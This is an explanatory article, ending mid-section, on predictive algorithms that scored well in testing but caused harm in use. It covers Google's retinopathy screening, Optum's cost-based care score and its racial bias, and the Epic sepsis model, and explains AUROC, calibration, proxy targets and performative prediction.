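# Unintended harm from deployed algorithms that tested well

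## What a test score measures and what deployment changes

Algorithms that score people, images or places help to decide who gets extra medical care, which welfare claims an office investigates, where the police patrol and what appears at the top of a social media feed. Developers normally test these systems on stored data before putting them into use. Many do well, but some of those have gone on to harm people unintentionally. The harm has recurring causes that a good test score does not rule out. Developers may choose a quantity that is easy to measure but differs from the one that matters. The people or conditions in use may differ from those in the data. Someone may use the system for a job it wasn't designed for, or its output may change the behaviour it predicts.

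### Eye screening in Thailand

Google studied its system for detecting diabetic retinopathy both on stored photographs and in working clinics. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes. It can lead to blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. Its health ministry wants to screen 60% of these patients each year but has been reaching fewer than half, partly because too few people are trained to grade the photographs.

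*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) tested the system on almost 30,000 photographs from the archives of the national screening programme. It compared the results with those of 13 doctors, nurses and technicians who grade photographs for the programme. The system caught about 97% of the photographs that showed disease serious enough for a referral, and the graders caught about 74%. The system wrongly flagged about 4% of the photographs without such disease, compared with 2% for the graders.

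Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then watched nurses use the system in 11 Thai clinics and interviewed them about it for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported in *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* that more than a fifth of the photographs got no grade. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and, to protect its accuracy, had set it to reject any image below a quality threshold. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light.

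A rejected photograph meant an automatic referral, so the patient had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. That was hard on people who could not easily take time off work or had no car. Nurses lost time retaking or editing photographs, and resented sending away patients whose eyes looked healthy to them. The system also had to upload each image for processing, so a slow internet connection meant a longer wait for patients who had been there since six in the morning. One nurse described getting through only ten people in the first two hours. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* recounts that some nurses discouraged patients from joining the study because a referral might cause them trouble.

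The archive test could not show this problem because it did not cover what happened in a clinic after a photograph was rejected. It left out 4,595 photographs, about 15% of the total, that the system or the human grader had judged ungradable, and the paper acknowledges that this may have inflated the results. The rejections were often sound. Specialists reviewed a sample of photographs where the system and the grader disagreed about quality, and they sided with the system about 71% of the time.

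During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected photograph alongside the patient's records before anyone ordered a referral. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that this reduced unnecessary travel and missed work, but gives no figures. The harm on record is modest and consists of waiting, extra journeys and worry. The system also sped up some referrals, since a nurse with a clear positive result could refer a patient at once, while the old route through a distant specialist could take up to ten weeks.

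Later publications support the system's accuracy. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, while retina specialists reading the same images caught 84.8%, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The clinics screened these patients between December 2018 and March 2020, so the figures describe the system's early use and cannot show whether later repairs worked. Nearly a third of the patients received a referral, a figure that combines referrals for eye disease, low vision and ungradable photographs.

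In a commentary on that study, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee (2022) called the expected benefits to patients "implied but unproven". One of these was that patients who get their result on the spot would be more likely to keep the follow-up appointment. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review that pools several studies, offers some support by finding that uptake did improve. But the pooled studies lack data on ungradable images, so it is unknown how many patients dropped out at that point. The review also cites a count of nearly 31 studies of AI eye screening in poorer countries that left such images out of their results.

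The rejections continued for years in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied a random sample of 4,537 patients whom the same system had screened at 45 sites between 2019 and 2023. The system found 97.0% of the severe cases among the photographs it graded. However, it rejected 20.9% of all photographs, while ophthalmologists found 13.1% ungradable. Its rejection rate was about one in three among patients over 60. The system remains in use, and *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026) puts its total at more than a million screenings.

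### What the numbers mean

Engineers build a model like this one from *training data*, here more than 130,000 retinal photographs that people had graded. The preprint of the archive test, *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), describes the process. For each photograph, the network outputs numbers between 0 and 1 for its confidence in each level of severity. The training program compares these numbers with the known grade and slightly adjusts the network's millions of parameters, over and over, to bring the two closer. A model can fit its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, so developers keep some data out of training as a *held-out test set*. The model's *offline accuracy* is how well it predicts on this stored data, before anyone acts on its predictions.

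The Thai archive test was a demanding kind of test called *external validation*, which uses data from a place or period not used to build the model. It covered 13 regions and many makes of camera. But it was still offline, so no patient was waiting for the result and nobody travelled because of it.

Even an external validation depends on whose answers count as correct. The Thai team asked specialists to review mainly the photographs on which the system and the human grader disagreed, and otherwise treated the answer they agreed on as correct. When Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues estimated what a full review would have found, the system's figure fell from 97% to about 86%, and the graders' figure fell to about 61%. By that estimate, the original figures had overstated the performance of both, though the system still did better than the graders.

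People use "accuracy" loosely for several different measures, and a table of counts shows how they differ. Suppose the Indian clinics screen 10,000 patients with gradable photographs, and the rates Brant and colleagues measured for severe disease hold exactly.

| | Severe disease | No severe disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as severe | 359 | 347 | 706 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 9,283 | 9,294 |
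| Total | 370 | 9,630 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags, here 359 of 370, or 97%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the model flags, here 347 of 9,630, or 3.6%. (Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, which is 96.4% here.) The *positive predictive value*, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 359 of 706, or about 51%. Although the model catches nearly every severe case and flags few of the people without the condition, about half of the people it flags don't have it.

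The reason is the *base rate*, the share of true cases in the population to which someone applies the model. Here it is 3.7%, and so many people lack severe disease that a small percentage of them makes a large crowd. With sensitivity s, false positive rate f and base rate b, the relation is

PPV = s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

If s and f stay the same, the PPV rises to about 87% at a base rate of 20% and falls to about 21% at a base rate of 1%. A developer who reports only the PPV from a hospital where many patients have the disease therefore gives little information about how the system would perform in a village clinic where few do. How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens next. In the Indian programme, many people wrongly flagged for severe disease had a milder form that called for a referral anyway. The few severe cases that the system graded too low were all graded as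 moderate, so those patients were referred too.

All of these figures depend on a threshold. The model gives each case a score, and somebody decides how high that score must be to raise a flag. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also raises more false alarms. The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises performance across all thresholds. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the Thai archive test, the AUROC was about 0.99. It measures what statisticians call *discrimination*, the ability to tell positive cases from negative ones.

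AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every score is halved, AUROC stays the same, even though a patient with a 40% risk now appears to have a 20% risk. AUROC doesn't measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, 20% of the cases scored 20% turn out positive. A doctor who weighs a 20% risk of death against a drug's side effects needs good calibration, but a clinic that only ranks patients for a fixed number of beds can do without it.

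### Ways for a good score to mislead

Harm can start with the choice of what to predict. A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that developers train a model to predict in place of the one that matters. For example, an insurer looking for its sickest members may train a model on what each member cost, because it has good records of costs. If the members who cost the most are not the sickest, the model can predict cost very accurately and still pick the wrong people. The test will not reveal this error because it also checks the model's predictions against costs.

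Records can also have *selective labels*, meaning that they include outcomes only for the cases somebody chose to examine. A tax office knows which returns were false only among those it audited, so neither training nor testing covers the returns its auditors habitually passed over.

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. The distribution of the inputs x, written p(x), can change, as when a model trained on sharp photographs is given ones that nurses took in dim rooms. The base rate of the outcome y, p(y), can change, as when a model from a specialist eye hospital moves to a general clinic where few people have severe disease. The relation between input and outcome, p(y | x), can also change. After a better treatment arrives, for example, the same blood test result goes with fewer deaths, and a model that learned the old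 relation overstates the risk. New thresholds or recalibration may correct for a changed base rate, while a changed relation usually requires new data.

*Use outside the intended setting* means applying a system to inputs, people or decisions it was not designed or tested for. For example, a face-matching program that works on passport portraits may fail on a blurred frame from a shop camera. Such use often involves a distribution shift, but one that results from someone's choice, unlike the shifts that can occur when a patient population ages or a disease spreads.

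A *feedback loop* occurs when a model's outputs change the data or behaviour that it or its successor learns from. If police record more crime where they patrol more, a model that learns from those records will recommend patrolling the same streets again.

In the Thai clinics, the photographs differed from those used in testing. The system rejected photographs that fell below its quality threshold, and the referral rule meant that those patients had to travel elsewhere. The system's grades did not affect the photographs it later received. When people do respond to predictions, their responses can change the inputs, and the analysis has to account for that too.

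### When the prediction changes the world

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) supplied a mathematical framework for models that alter what they predict. In ordinary machine learning, a fixed distribution D generates the data, and the developer looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average error on D. The paper replaces D with D(θ), the distribution of data that arises once the model with parameters θ is in use. For example, if a bank predicts that a borrower may default, it charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely.

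A model's error then has to count on the data that the model itself brings about. This is the *performative risk*:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ),

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of how wrong the prediction is on a case Z. The parameter θ appears twice, once as the prediction and once as a cause of the data. Two different models can now lay claim to being the best. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest performative risk of all. A *performatively stable* model has the lowest error on the data that its own deployment produces, so a developer who retrains on those data gets the same model back. Nothing in the definition of stability compares this model with others that would have produced different data.

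In an invented example, a bank assigns one default probability θ to a whole group of borrowers, and because of the interest it then charges, the share that defaults is 0.3 + 0.5θ. The bank starts with θ = 0 and sees 30% default. It retrains, predicts 30%, and sees 45%. Over the next two rounds the default rate rises to 52.5% and 56.25%, and it eventually settles at 60%, where prediction and outcome agree. The model is then performatively stable and perfectly calibrated, but twice as many borrowers default as at the start.

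With squared error as the loss, the optimal model is at θ = 1, where the bank predicts that everybody will default, and 80% do. The performative risk falls as θ rises, from 0.30 at θ = 0, where the fewest people default, to 0.24 at the stable point and 0.20 at θ = 1. The error is lower at θ = 1 than at the stable point because outcomes are more uniform and so easier to predict. Neither the stable model nor the optimal one is good for the borrowers, because the loss measures only prediction error, not how their lives go. A developer could include defaults in the loss, but few prediction models are trained with such a loss.

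Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped) and the data do not shift too sharply when the model's parameters, θ, change. Under similar conditions, every stable model lies near an optimal one, and the less the data shift, the nearer it lies. These theorems are reassuring about prediction error, but they do not establish whether the stable model's effects are desirable.

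### How harm can raise the score

Doctors often deploy a model without later updating it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) asked in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* whether harm from such a model would show up in its later test scores. They call a model *harmful* if some group of patients fares worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one, and *self-fulfilling* if its AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before. Their main result is that a model can be both harmful and self-fulfilling.

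In one illustration, a hospital wants to spare patients with end-stage cancer the side effects of radiotherapy, so it treats only those predicted to live longest. A model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and its predictions are correct because patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiation. The hospital therefore withholds radiation from patients it would have helped, they die even sooner, and the model separates the two groups better than it did on the old records.

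In an invented example, a model sorts 200 patients, all of whom receive treatment, into 100 at high risk and 100 at low risk. Sixty of the high-risk patients and 20 of the low-risk patients die. Computing the AUROC means pairing each of the 80 patients who died with each of the 120 who survived, which makes 9,600 pairs. In 4,800 pairs, the patient who died was in the high-risk group and the survivor was in the low-risk group, so the model ranked them correctly. In 4,000 pairs, both patients were in the same group, and these ties count half. The AUROC is (4,800 + 2,000) / 9,600, or 0.71.

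Now the doctors conclude that treating the high-risk group is futile, so they stop. Eighty of those patients die instead of 60, and nothing changes for the low-risk group. There are now 100 deaths and 100 survivors, which makes 10,000 pairs. The model ranks 6,400 of them correctly and ties 3,200, so its AUROC is (6,400 + 1,600) / 10,000, or 0.80. Twenty more people have died, but anyone who monitors the model by its AUROC will see an improvement.

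The reverse can also happen. Suppose the doctors had kept treating everyone and given the high-risk group extra care, so that only 30 of them died. The AUROC would have dropped to 0.57, and a hospital that withdrew the model for that reason would lose a tool that had saved 30 lives. In both versions only the high-risk group's care changes, so the AUROC follows the gap between the groups, rising when high-risk patients do worse and falling when they do better. To interpret a change in the AUROC, a reader needs to know whose treatment changed and in which direction.

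Calibration behaves differently, because losing it is a sign that something changed but not of whether the change was good or bad. Suppose the model had assigned risks of 60% and 20%, which matched the old records exactly. If the doctors stop treating the high-risk group, 80% of it dies, and if they give it extra care, 30% dies. Neither figure matches the predicted 60%. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if a model is calibrated on the historical data and stays calibrated after deployment, then for every type of patient either the treatment is the same as before or the change in treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

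Retraining would hide the damage further. A model retrained on records from after the change would assign 80% and 20%. It would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.80, and doctors who followed it would continue to withhold treatment from the high-risk group. The model would be performatively stable in the sense of Perdomo and colleagues, and the 20 extra deaths would be among the data supporting its predictions.

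These results rest on proofs and simulations, not hospital data. The proofs assume a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow tumour growth, and an old policy of treating either everybody or nobody; more complicated cases remain unresolved. In the simulations, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and the AUROC sometimes rose by more than 0.1. Doctors already follow a practice that could allow such harm. In small cell lung cancer, they use prognostic scores expressly to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook, on the assumption that more treatment would be futile. This does no harm if the assumption is right, but if it is wrong for some patients, the records will tend to keep supporting it because those patients do badly.

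The article criticises regulators on this ground. Guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration and the European Medicines Agency calls for monitoring after deployment, but focuses on predictive performance. The article favours a cluster randomised trial, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Where that is not feasible, a hospital can compare patient outcomes before and after it introduces the model, though treatments and policies may change over the same period for unrelated reasons.

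## A health-care risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American hospitals run *care management* programmes for patients with complicated health needs. These patients get dedicated nurses, help with coordinating treatment and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so hospitals can offer them to only a few patients, and they rely on software to find the ones who need them most. One of the most widely used products is Impact Pro, from Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

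*Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019) reports that the algorithm has scored more than 70 million patients, while KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) reports 100 million. The industry estimates that commercial scores of this kind cover about 200 million Americans a year.

Impact Pro's score predicted what each patient's care would cost in the following year. Cost made some sense as a proxy for illness, since sicker patients generally cost more. Hospitals also had reason to care about cost because new contracts with insurers were passing some of the financial risk of patients' care on to them, as Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019) explains.

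The industry judged these scores by how well they predicted cost. *Accuracy of Claims-Based Risk Scoring Models* (Hileman and Steele, 2016), a study for the Society of Actuaries, tested Impact Pro and its competitors on the insurance claims of a million people. Impact Pro used one year's diagnoses and prescriptions to predict individuals' costs the next year, and explained 20.7% of the variation. It ranked second among the six models given the same kinds of data, whose results ranged from 10.0% to 22.0%. The study also checked the models separately by disease, age, sex and region, but not by race.

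### Equal scores, unequal illness

Outside researchers can rarely examine how a commercial algorithm works, but for *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had the score's inputs, outputs and target, along with patients' medical records. They did not name the product, but journalists soon identified it as Optum's.

The data covered a large academic hospital's primary care patients under the new kind of contract from 2013 to 2015. The main comparison was between 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, all of them insured. The hospital obtained a score for each patient every year. It automatically put forward anyone above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

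At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had worse diabetes, hypertension, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Their systolic blood pressure, for example, was 5.7 mmHg higher.

To measure how this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a programme without the gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and gave the place to the Black patient if that patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year the score was supposed to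 predict, which no hospital knows in advance. The 46.5% therefore measures the disparity, and a better score would not necessarily reach it.

The study showed that the score selected patients unequally, but it did not track whether the health of those who missed out suffered. Powers told HMP Global Learning Network that there is "moderate quality evidence" that care management improves the health patients report and sometimes prevents emergency visits and hospital admissions. Powers therefore thought it reasonable to infer "real consequences" for Black patients. That inference is plausible, but the size of any harm is unknown. The researchers' checks ruled out a large effect of the programme on the laboratory measures within the same year, so missing out on a place probably did not make those measures worsen quickly.

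In written testimony to the US Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) wrote of "untold harm" and of biased decisions affecting hundreds of millions of patients a year. That number is similar to the estimate of how many people such tools score, most of whom would not have been near the cut-off for a programme.

### Why the accuracy test found nothing wrong

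The score predicted cost well for both Black and White patients. Among patients with a median score, Black patients later had average costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Because the score was well calibrated for cost in each group, it would have passed an audit that compared predicted and actual costs by race.

Spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients. The difference was still $1,144 when the researchers matched the particular conditions. Black patients had less surgery in hospital and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency care and dialysis. Lack of insurance cannot explain the difference in spending, since everyone in the study was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues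 suggest other causes, including poor transport, jobs and child care that leave little time for appointments, distrust of the health system, and doctors' treatment of Black patients. They did not measure how much each contributed.

Black patients in this sample cost more on average than white patients, $8,442 a year against $7,540, although accounts of the case sometimes suggest they cost less. Their average score was also slightly higher. But they were much sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2, so their scores were still too low for how ill they were.

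A perfect forecast of cost can produce this result. In an invented example, people in groups A and B are equally ill, but the health system spends $2,000 a year on each condition in group A and $1,500 in group B. Each dollar figure in the table applies to ten people.

| Chronic conditions | Cost per person, group A | Cost per person, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
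| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

Suppose a model predicts all these costs exactly and a programme has 20 places. If the hospital ranks people by predicted cost, it gives the places to the ten people in group A with five conditions and the ten with four. Nobody in group B gets a place, although ten people there also have five conditions. Ranking people by number of conditions would give each group ten places.

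At a score of $6,000, patients in group A have three conditions and patients in group B have four. The researchers found the same pattern at the hospital. The model does not need group membership as an input. If spending was just as unequal last year, last year's bills are enough to predict the difference.

### Training on illness

To test the effect of changing the target, Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on two thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three used the same method, without race as an input. One predicted total cost, another predicted the avoidable cost of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest.

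| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model predicted its own target best, but none predicted the others badly. The share of Black patients varied much more than predictive performance did, nearly doubling from the total-cost model to the chronic-conditions model. The chronic-conditions model's 26.7% is a more realistic guide to what a hospital could achieve than the simulated 46.5%, because the model used only information available in advance.

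The table also weakens the financial case for predicting total cost. Care management saves money mainly by preventing crises that lead to emergency visits and hospital stays, and it tends to increase spending on primary care. A hospital that wants those savings would do better to predict avoidable cost, which would also lead it to enrol more Black patients. Even the patients selected by the model for chronic conditions had almost as much avoidable cost as those selected by the model for total cost.

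After their analysis, the researchers contacted Optum, which repeated it on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but changed its target to an index that combined health with cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. The test used stored records, so it did not change which patients any hospital enrolled.

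### Optum's defence

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* includes Optum's reply. The company thanked the researchers for confirming that its model was "highly predictive of cost", but called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". It said the score was only one of many factors in choosing patients, and the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient. UnitedHealth added that Impact Pro also uses more than 600 clinical measures to find gaps in patients' care.

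The claim about cost is correct, but the criticism is that cost was the wrong thing to predict. The hospital was also using the product for a purpose its seller intended. According to *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019), Optum marketed Impact Pro as a way to find the people who would benefit most from such programmes. Hileman and Steele's product description, drawn from vendors' materials, also lists care management as a use.

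At the hospital in the study, doctors' judgement did little to offset the score. Black patients made up 19.2% of the people who enrolled. If the hospital had picked the same number of people from each band of scores at random, the figure would have been 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the people with the worst predicted health from each band would have raised it to 26.9%. However, doctors were not free to choose anyone they liked, because enrolment also depended on eligibility rules and other administrative matters.

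Other hospitals relied on the score less. Partners HealthCare in Boston had noticed that many patients with high scores lived in wealthy neighbourhoods, so it also considered chronic conditions, missed appointments and emergency visits when choosing patients for its programme. Christine Vogeli, who directed population health research at Partners and co-wrote the study, said in *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* that only about 15% of the programme's candidates had qualified on the score alone. Partners stopped using the score for the programme in 2019 and switched to a tool based only on chronic conditions.

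The study covered a single medical centre, and Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, asked in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias* whether the fault lay in the tool or in how that centre used it. How much the bias affects enrolment does depend on local practice, as the example of Partners suggests. But Optum's replication found the disparity in the scores nationally, and *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* found a similar one in models trained on a nationally representative survey to predict who would have high medical expenses.

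### The limits of a better target

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a condition enters the records only if a doctor diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) examined this problem with a model that uses age, race or ethnicity, and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. Its scores underestimate the actual rate of diabetes in every group, especially among Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. People who make fewer visits to a doctor have fewer chances to be diagnosed. If Black patients in the hospital study made fewer visits, they were even sicker than the count of 4.8 conditions suggests, and a score trained on diagnoses would still rank some of them too low.

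Sometimes cost is the only target available. Researchers disagree about how much changing the inputs can then help. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide by Obermeyer and others, which says that a wrong target is far more common than other kinds of algorithmic bias. According to the guide, a model trained to predict a biased proxy will be biased "regardless" of its inputs.

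*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) gives a reason to doubt that last claim. It uses the data from the hospital study to train simple and complex models that predict cost, then tests how well each model identifies people who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. Leaving out some of the inputs could make a model both more accurate at this task and fairer.

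Suppose the model in the invented example used the number of conditions each person has but not last year's bills. It would predict the average cost, $8,750, for everyone with five conditions, whichever group they belong to. Its forecasts would now be wrong for all 60 people, but the 20 sickest would get the places. A developer who chose inputs by how much they improved the cost forecast would put the bills back in.

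### Regulators and continued use

New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth on October 25, 2019, the day the study appeared in print. According to the Star Tribune, they told the company to either show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker also wrote to major insurers. As of November 2019, Optum had not said whether it would adopt the new target.

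More than four years later, Obermeyer told the Senate that many of the biased algorithms the team had studied were still in use, without saying whether Impact Pro was among them. Many developers were still selling predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs". At the same hearing, Wyden said that the federal health department did not yet oversee such systems (*Wyden Statement at Finance Committee Hearing on AI in Health Care*, 2024).

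By then, the federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services had told the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans to make sure an algorithm did not perpetuate or worsen existing bias before they used it. Fierce Healthcare's *As AI adoption in healthcare grows, Senate lawmakers weigh regulation, payment approaches* quotes the memo with this instruction. An insurer that checked predictions only against costs could still miss a bias like the one in Impact Pro's score.

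Obermeyer proposed that Medicare and other public programmes use their buying power to make developers state exactly what their algorithms predict. Developers could not describe a forecast of cost as a measure of health. Each algorithm would then be tested on independent data, both overall and for protected groups. Obermeyer has an interest in such testing as a co-founder of Dandelion Health, which offers it, though the service is free and charities pay for it. The proposal would not require developers to reveal how their models work, but the hospital study suggests that this matters little, because the researchers found the bias by comparing the scores with patients' health.

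## A sepsis alert used in hundreds of American hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Cheney, in *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis*, cites federal estimates that at least 1.7 million American adults develop it each year and about 270,000 die. Patients who get antibiotics and intravenous fluids early are more likely to survive. But the first signs, such as a change in pulse or temperature, have many possible causes, and a nurse looking after several patients may not notice a pattern forming.

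Software can look for the pattern in patients' electronic records. Epic Systems' records software covers 54% of American patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024). The company released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The first version is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the total into a risk. It uses 50 variables, including vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders, existing illnesses and earlier hospital visits, according to an Epic nursing director interviewed in Siwicki's *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*.

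The software gives each patient a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. It alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and Piatek reports in *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that many hospitals chose 5 or 6.

Epic built the model from 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. In the training data, it counted cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Karandeep Singh, a Michigan researcher who helped evaluate the model, said that Epic had therefore trained it to predict sepsis "recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

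This is a proxy target, like the costs in Impact Pro. Billing habits differ between hospitals, and a patient whose sepsis no doctor noticed goes into the training data as a patient without sepsis. Timing matters even more, because an alert is useful only if it comes before the doctor diagnoses sepsis.

### The Michigan validation

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone published an independent evaluation. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system in 2018 and 2019. They defined sepsis by clinical criteria close to those of the federal health agencies and found an AUROC of 0.63.

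At Michigan's threshold of 6, the model raised an alert for 6,971 patients, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. A doctor who examined each patient at the first alert would have seen about eight patients for every case. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports 109 evaluations per case for a doctor who responds to every alert to look for sepsis that occurs within the next four hours.

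Doctors caught many of the cases that the model missed. About 60% of the patients it missed received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours of its onset.

| Patients with sepsis | Timely antibiotics | No timely antibiotics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 660 | 183 | 843 |
| No alert | about 1,030 | about 680 | 1,709 |

The 183 patients in the top row are the ones an alert might have helped. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich describes them as 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed, but they are 7% of all the patients with sepsis. The model flagged about 21% of the patients with sepsis who went without timely antibiotics, but it alerted on 38 patients for each one it found.

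So many alerts can cause *alert fatigue*, in which staff who receive many false alarms tend to start ignoring all of them. The study counted alerts but did not measure how nurses and doctors reacted to them.

### Epic's reply and the definition of sepsis

Epic objected that Michigan's threshold was too low. The company told Jercich that a low threshold suits a rapid response team that wants to assess many patients, while attending doctors and nurses would need a higher one with fewer false alarms. Epic also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it, and that it would probably have identified the 183 patients in real use.

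The threshold does affect the number of alerts, but 6 was within Epic's suggested range, and a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds missed at 6. The threshold also cannot explain the AUROC of 0.63, which does not depend on it. The point about the 183 patients is fair if their doctors would have acted on the alert.

Epic also disputed the researchers' description of the model as secret. It told Fierce Healthcare that customers could see the full formula and its inputs (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Outside researchers and patients did not have the same access.

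Epic and the researchers also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its billing-code definition was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. An Epic spokesperson later told Becker's Hospital Review that sepsis has no universally accepted definition. Both statements are true, and the choice of definition can greatly change how well the model appears to perform. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) used diagnosis codes at a South Carolina hospital and found an AUROC of 0.834, a sensitivity of 86% and a PPV of 34%.

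The model also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three external validations of the model, covering more than 900,000 cases, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Results varied widely between hospitals. According to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, a study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Sepsis may be harder to detect in patients who are already very ill.

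### How treatment leaks into the prediction

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a test for lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen) and often antibiotics. Version 1 used medication orders from the electronic record, including those for antibiotics, as inputs, so its score rose when a doctor ordered antibiotics. If the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis an hour later, an evaluation that looked only at scores before that moment would count the high score as an early warning, even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this *label leakage* because the inputs contain information about the answer.

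An invented example shows how much leakage can inflate a model's measured accuracy. Of 1,000 patients, 50 develop sepsis. Doctors order antibiotics for 40 of those 50 before it develops, and for 100 of the other 950. A model that outputs 1 for patients with an antibiotic order and 0 for the rest has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 89%. Its AUROC is 0.85, higher than any Epic reported for version 1. If only scores from before the orders count, every patient has a score of 0 and the AUROC is 0.5.

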